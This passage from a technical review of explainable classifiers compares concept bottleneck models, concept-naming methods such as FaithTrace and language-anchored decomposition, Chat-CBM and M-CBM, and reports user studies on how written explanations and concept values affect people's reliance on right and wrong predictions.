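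In one of their other checks, the researchers moved the features by 1% to 32% of their length, both towards and away from each phrase, and measured the network's confidence in the class relative to its closest rival. Moving away from FaithTrace's top three phrases on ResNet-18 lowered confidence by a total of 0.19 over six steps, compared with 0.09 for TEXTER and 0.05 for random phrases. Including the rival class adds information to the first test because, with a linear last layer, the class score alone would change by exactly the influence times the step size. But the test still moves the features along the same directions, so it can't show whether those directions match the meanings of the phrases.

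### Does the direction mean what the phrase says?

To check the directions, Yamauchi and colleagues moved features far in the direction for a phrase and generated images from them. For "sandy-colored plumage", the images emphasised sandy colours and feather-like shapes. These results are encouraging but cover only a few examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, also cite evidence that networks process artificial images differently from natural ones.

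Their own experiment shows how much a direction named after a concept can reflect things that merely accompany it. They trained a linear classifier to detect a concept, such as "horse", from a network's features. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish images without horses that the first had wrongly accepted from other images without horses. The second classifier never received a picture of a horse, so it could only have learned what tends to accompany horses. Across 148 concepts, it detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' directions were also similar, with a cosine of 0.62, though some similarity is expected because the first classifier's mistakes supplied training images for the second. These directions came from example images rather than phrases, so the figures apply more directly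 to ExAID than to FaithTrace, but CLIP also learned from photographs in which horses and fields appear together.

The map to CLIP also adds errors. Moayeri and colleagues found that in many cases the map could predict more than 60% of the variation in one model's features from another's. That is high for such a simple map, but it can leave a good deal unexplained. Any feature that W discards is also missing from every direction v, so no phrase can name it, however much it affects the label. Moayeri and colleagues suggested deriving the map from the network's own final layer to preserve the network's behaviour, but left this for future work.

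CLIP has known weaknesses with the language that explanations need. Moayeri and colleagues found that its text encoder often ignores negation, so "no rosy breast" may point in much the same direction as "rosy breast". In their test with 28 attributes, colours were the least reliable. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP doesn't naturally tie attributes to objects when it matches images with text, which would make it hard to tell a red head and white breast from a white head and red breast. A linear correction to the text encodings reduces this problem. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports that spurious correlations are also widespread in CLIP.

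Finally, FaithTrace outputs only a ranked list of the phrases with the largest positive influence. It therefore never reports evidence against the label, and the top three phrases may all describe the same colour in different words. The influences don't add up to the class score, so they can't justify a sentence attributing half of the score to the plumage. Turning the phrases into a sentence requires a verbalizer, which can omit, invent or reorder them.

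### Rebuilding the features from named concepts

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, require the named concepts to account for the network's features together, instead of scoring each phrase separately. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, also leaves the network unchanged. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat.
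2. A program draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on each training image, and CLIP scores how well the circled image matches each phrase. The scores form a matrix S.
3. With S fixed, the program finds a pattern of network features for each phrase, so that the patterns, weighted by the scores, come as close as possible to the real features A:

minimise ½ × |A − S × Pᵀ|², with no negative entries in P

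4. For a new image, the patterns P stay fixed and the program finds the non-negative amounts of each that best rebuild the features. It then feeds the rebuilt features into the network's own last layer and checks whether the label stays the same.

Suppose "pointy ears" has the pattern (2, 0), "green eyes" has (1, 1), and an image has the features (5, 1). Twice the ears pattern plus the eyes pattern equals the image's features exactly. If the network's weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −1, the ears add 2.0 to the score and the eyes subtract 0.5, for a total of 1.5. This method could therefore supply concept contributions for a network that has a linear last layer but is not a concept bottleneck model.

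The percentages that Akash and colleagues print beside each concept measure its share in rebuilding the features, not its contribution to the label. In this example, the ears would get 74% and the eyes 26%, although the eyes counted against the label. A sentence based on these percentages would also need the contributions to say correctly whether each concept counted for or against the label.

On 500 ImageNet classes, the rebuilt features always gave the same label as the originals. A version that learned the scores freely, without any language, did equally well, so this test isn't demanding. The versions differed when the researchers removed the most important concepts and measured how much the prediction worsened. The score was 0.902 with the phrases and 0.507 without them. FACE, a rival method with unnamed concepts, scored 0.939. Akash and colleagues conclude that the phrases help find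 patterns that matter to the network instead of merely labelling them.

The removal test is good evidence that the patterns affect the label, but not that their names are correct. Swapping two names would leave every score unchanged, as with the ear detectors in the sheep study. The evidence for the names comes from heatmaps of where each concept is active, and these vary in quality. On photographs of guitars, "maple neck" consistently marked the neck. On photographs of skin lesions, the concepts mostly marked the border and the surrounding skin rather than the interior that dermatologists rely on, and the removal score was only 0.418. Akash and colleagues report this as a limitation.

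The method worked least well on a vision transformer. Rebuilding the features preserved 98% of the labels, but removing concepts had almost no effect, with a score of 0.02. This network divides the image into patches and predicts the label from a separate summary token. That token had already collected information from the patches before the researchers removed any concepts, so the information could still reach the prediction. The heatmaps were also vague. The one for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" covered the rocks and water around a crocodile.

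## How do generated sentences compare with concept bottleneck models?

A sentence and a list of concept values can give the same reason for a prediction, but they let a user do different things with it. A user may want to check the reason, correct it and see whether the label changes, look for faults that affect many predictions, or understand an unusual case.

Concept values are most useful to people who audit or edit a classifier. In a linear bottleneck, an auditor can sort thousands of predictions by one concept's contribution, and a user can change a concept's value and see the new label.

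Sentences do better when the reader isn't a specialist or the case is unusual. They can use words outside the concept list and express relations. They also take less training to read. A newcomer may not realise that a value of −1.5 with a weight of −0.8 supports the woodpecker, but "because the breast is less rosy than usual" is clear. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people judged the credibility of news and social media posts more accurately with text explanations than with graphical ones.

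Accuracy alone doesn't show whether generated sentences are better than concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Explanation bottleneck models are more accurate than label-free CBMs, but image features that bypass the sentence contributed to that accuracy. MedCBR also has such a bypass, which raised its scores by one or two points on medical images and by 13 on birds.

| What the user wants to do | Concept values in a linear bottleneck | Sentence written after or beside the label | Sentence that produces the label |
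|---|---|---|---|
| Check a reason | Compare the value with the photograph and read its contribution | Compare the sentence with the photograph; its link to the label is unknown | Compare the sentence with the photograph, then delete a phrase to estimate its effect |
| Correct it | Change the value and recompute the label | Editing the sentence changes nothing | Edit the sentence and run the classifier again |
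| Find systematic faults | Inspect the weights, or sort predictions by one contribution | Read and group many sentences | Read and group many sentences, then test edits |
| Understand a case outside the concept list | Add a concept and retrain | The sentence can describe it, but the classifier may not have used it | The sentence can describe it, and the classifier receives the description |

A verbalizer attached to a true bottleneck gives the user both forms. The user can change a value and generate the sentence again.

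### Correcting a concept value

Suppose the head of a red-headed woodpecker is in shadow, so the detector gives "red head" the average value of zero. With the weights from the earlier example, the red-headed woodpecker scores 1.7 and the downy woodpecker 2.3, so the model predicts the wrong bird. A birdwatcher who can make out the red can enter a new value v. Each unit adds 1.2 to the score for the red-headed woodpecker and nothing to its rival's, so the label changes when

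1.7 + 1.2 × v > 2.3, or v > 0.5

The birdwatcher has to choose a number, and few people know what 2.0 standard deviations of redness looks like. An interface can offer a yes-or-no button instead and convert "yes" into a typical value for training photographs with red heads.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe how their model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that concept to zero, the model switched to the correct diagnosis.

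Corrections work less well when the concept values leak information about the label. In *Chat-CBM*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that correcting the concepts of a standard CBM for white blood cells was ineffective, even though the model classified 98.8% of the cells correctly. They attribute the failure to severe leakage.

Editing a generated sentence usually doesn't change the classifier's prediction. If a doctor changes "spiculated margin" to "smooth margin" in a MedCBR narrative, the diagnosis stays the same. An edit can change the prediction only if the classifier takes the sentence as input, as in the caption bottleneck of Cagliyan and colleagues. Even then, the user has no fixed weight from which to predict how much a new phrase will change the score.

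### Correcting a prediction in conversation

Chat-CBM is a design between the two. It keeps the concept detector but replaces the final linear layer with a language model that receives the concepts as words:

1. An ordinary CBM computes the concept values and makes a shortlist of the highest-scoring classes.
2. A program lists the names of all concepts with values above 0.5. If the detector uses CLIP instead of human concept labels, the program lists the ten highest-scoring concepts.
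3. A frozen language model receives this list, the shortlist, some solved examples for each class and, optionally, a description of each class.
4. The language model writes an analysis and chooses a class. The user can then reply, and the model chooses again.

In an example from He and colleagues, the photograph shows a crested auklet, a black seabird, but the detector wrongly reports a black eye and a black bill, and the language model chooses the rhinoceros auklet. Three replies each change the answer to the crested auklet. One corrects the colours of the eye and bill. Another mentions a forward-arching feather on the head, which was not among the model's concepts. An ordinary CBM could not use this information because it has no weight for the feather, but the language model already associates such a feather with crested auklets.

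The remaining reply is an instruction to compare the whole set of concepts with the examples rather than rely on one or two. It adds no information about the bird, but the label changes, so the same concepts can support either species depending on how the user asks. A user who suspects the wrong species could rephrase the request until the model predicts it, which is impossible with the fixed weights of a concept bottleneck model.

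With LLaMA-3-70B as the language model, Chat-CBM raised accuracy on the bird dataset from 75.2% to 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of a network without a bottleneck. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animals, accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.4%. Some of this performance comes from the class descriptions in the prompt. With a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on birds was 64.5% without them and 77.1% with them. The label therefore depends on how the language model combines uncertain concepts with textbook knowledge, and there is no table of weights for that step.

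He et al. say that using words instead of numbers prevents leakage. This claim seems too strong, because the shortlist still comes from the numerical values. In the bird experiments, the shortlist contained only two species, so a linear classifier had ruled out the other 198 before the language model wrote its analysis.

The correction tests used software in place of human users. For datasets with concept labels, a program supplied the correct values. For the others, a second language model that knew the correct class chose one concept to add, remove or emphasise at each step. Within five steps, Chat-CBM overtook conventional CBMs trained on all the data. A model that knows the correct class can choose unusually helpful edits, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would achieve.

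### Taking the concepts from the trained model

Chat-CBM lets the user add new concepts when the concept list is incomplete. De Santis and colleagues try to start with a better list. Their method, M-CBM, uses the concepts that an ordinary image classifier has already learned, rather than ones suggested by people or a language model.

They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's features, as Yeo and colleagues did for intensive-care data. GPT-4.1 names each entry by comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't, and is told not to use class names. Because each name is only a guess about what the entry detects, GPT-4.1 then marks each named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. They train a new bottleneck layer on those labels instead of using the autoencoder's values directly, and a sparse linear classifier then predicts the class.

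To compare models fairly, the researchers count how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of a class score, ignoring the signs of the contributions. For the woodpecker, the two largest contributions account for only 88%, so the count is three. The table shows accuracy in percent when this count averages five over all images and classes.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
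| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |

MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes the method as restricting each prediction to five concepts. Five is an average and covers 95% of the contributions, so a sentence listing five concepts will usually be nearly complete but can omit a contributing concept for a particular image.

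M-CBM's concepts were also easier to predict than those of a rival model that used a language model's list of concepts. On birds, the average AUROC was 90.04% for M-CBM and 62.03% for the rival. But GPT-4.1 also supplied the test labels, so these scores show that the concepts are consistent without showing that their names are right. Some of the concepts for harmless moles referred to skin tone, perhaps because the highlighting in the images misled GPT-4.1.

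M-CBM is also a new classifier, so an accurate sentence about its concept contributions explains its own predictions, which sometimes differ from those of the network that supplied the concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method for CLIP that departs further from the original model by using a language model to remove shortcuts such as background concepts. That may produce a better classifier, but its concept list can't show whether the original relied on backgrounds.

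De Santis and colleagues also found a problem with the method of Srivastava and colleagues, which labels each concept only on images of the classes assigned to it. With random words as concepts, the method came close to the original network's accuracy on birds using only one or two concepts per prediction. If a concept is labeled positive for only one species, learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. The earlier finding that this model needs only about five concepts per class is therefore weaker evidence for its explanations than it appears. M-CBM reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since versions with random words still did much better than chance.

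### Concept bottlenecks for text

Text classifiers can use the same design. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Text Bottleneck Models, which build their own concept lists by finding examples they predict wrongly. Suppose a model predicts the star rating of a restaurant review from only two concepts, "food quality" and "atmosphere". A three-star review that praises both but complains about a limited menu gets the same concept values as a five-star review that praises everything. A language model receives such examples and proposes a new concept, "menu variety", which the system keeps if it improves the predictions. The process runs for 30 rounds.

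For each review, a language model then answers a question about each concept and quotes the relevant words. A positive answer becomes +1, a negative one −1, and anything else 0. A linear layer computes the rating from these numbers. The user can check each number against the quotation, although the language model may have relied on other parts of the review. The numbers lose distinctions that a sentence could express. For example, under one published concept definition, a product review that both praises and criticises the build quality scores 0, the same as a review that never mentions it.

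Across 12 datasets, Text Bottleneck Models were competitive with GPT-4 prompted with a few examples but did worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The language model measured concepts well in reviews but less well in fake news.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) train a layer of concept neurons inside the classifier. They use similarity between sentence embeddings as the training labels, which avoids querying a language model for every concept and text. This version classified 93.1% of Yelp reviews correctly. Accuracy rose to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary fine-tuned model, when they set each concept's label to zero for texts outside the class that the concept came from. This resembles the labelling that let random words work so well for birds, so the extra accuracy may partly reflect concept neurons that have learned the class.

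The best demonstration of concept bottleneck models concerns a fault that affects many predictions. Someone might not want the concept "overpriced" to affect a restaurant's rating, since people disagree about what is expensive. Removing the neuron for that concept changed the predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive in one step, which editing explanations one at a time could not have done. Another language model classified 2,162 of those reviews (79%) as saying the restaurant was overpriced. For the remaining 21%, the neuron may have responded to something else, or the checking model may have missed the complaint.

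Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text. Its concept neurons don't carry all the information needed to choose the next word, so the model also has unnamed neurons. To keep concept information out of the unnamed neurons, a separate classifier is trained to predict the concept from them, while they are trained to keep its predictions near chance. In a test on news with four concepts (world, sport, business and technology), turning one concept neuron up and the others off produced text on the chosen topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% when the model was trained without the separate classifier. A chatbot with similar neurons could detect harmful requests and switch between harmless and toxic replies.

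A generator with neurons named for concepts offers control over what an explanation mentions, but it gives no evidence about why a classifier chose a label. A bird classifier's concept values could perhaps set those neurons, so that a high value for "red head" makes the sentence mention it. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and the unnamed neurons could still add a mention of a tree trunk.

Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, turns concept scores into written rules that apply to every case. The rules specify what a customer-service model should emphasise in different situations. Replies succeeded in 29 of 30 dialogues with the rules and in 28 without them, so the experiment is too small to show a benefit.

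### Do concept values help people decide?

Most tests of corrections use programs that are given the right concept values. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested real users. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. The concept bottleneck model used six concepts and classified eight of the ten items correctly.

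| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People did better on emails with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three kinds did not differ significantly overall. The concepts helped most when the model was wrong. People who saw the concepts but could not edit them were right about 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, and they did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

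About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The rest were 86% accurate on sparrows, significantly better than with the label alone. These people may have been more motivated, as Bogani and colleagues acknowledge, although leaving out non-editors made no difference for emails.

People were more likely to change wrong concept values than correct ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%, and editing did not improve accuracy. People left most detection errors uncorrected, even though fixing one took a single click. An experiment that assumes perfect corrections will therefore overstate the benefit of editing for ordinary users.

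The tasks were also easier than many real ones because they had only two classes and six concepts, and the researchers chose bird photographs in which every relevant feature was visible. A model with 112 concepts would take users much more effort to work with. Neither experiment included written explanations, so the results can't show whether a sentence would have helped more.

### A radiologist compares concepts with reports

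*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) compares concepts with generated text. Its model, XpertXAI, detects 17 concepts in chest X-rays, such as "mass" and "irregular hilum" (an abnormality where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung). A radiologist took about 20 minutes to list them. A decision tree predicts the disease from the concept scores, and the explanation is the two highest-scoring concepts. The generated text came from CXR-LLaVA, a vision-language model that writes radiology reports.

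A radiologist rated explanations from XpertXAI and CXR-LLaVA for 40 X-rays with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones, on a scale from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI scored 3 on all the healthy cases and most of the cancers. CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on healthy cases but often scored poorly on cancers, because its explanations missed masses, added unrelated conditions or contradicted themselves. On a larger test set of 3,590 X-rays, XpertXAI captured 88.2% of the concepts in the original reports, compared with 41.8% for CXR-LLaVA.

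Unlike a fixed list of concept scores, CXR-LLaVA's output also changed with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether a healthy X-ray showed signs of cancer, its answer was usually a correct "no". When they asked which features of a healthy X-ray indicated cancer, its answer often described some.

This is good evidence that XpertXAI detects relevant findings better, but weaker evidence about which form of explanation is better. CXR-LLaVA was not explaining XpertXAI's predictions, so the comparison is partly between two systems for reading X-rays. Another bottleneck model, which learned its own concepts from reports, did well on cancers but often produced false findings on healthy scans. Expert-chosen concepts may therefore matter more than the bottleneck itself. Only one radiologist gave ratings, and the paper does not report whether they also helped choose the concepts.

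The ratings also measure clinical relevance rather than faithfulness. A concept can have one of the two highest scores without affecting the decision tree's prediction.

### Written explanations and wrong predictions

A clear sentence can make people too willing to accept a wrong label. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students, who each assessed 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction, with a written explanation, or with both. The text generator used the image features and the predicted label, as in the predict-then-explain design.

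Across all cases, the type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy. When the advice was wrong, however, participants with only written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and heatmaps, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps alone. The effect was strongest when radiologists had rated the explanation's content as relatively correct. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than with no explanation.

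On average, participants still ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last. They also estimated that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. User preference is therefore a poor reason to choose sentences over concept values. But Kayser and colleagues did not test concept values, so we can't conclude from their study that a list of concepts would be safer.

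*Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research that similarly found people tend to believe plausible long explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on the incorrect ones.

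People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, even compared with seeing no explanation. Conflicting concept values could give a similar warning, but a verbalizer can hide the conflict, as MedCBR did for the benign lesion on the mammogram.
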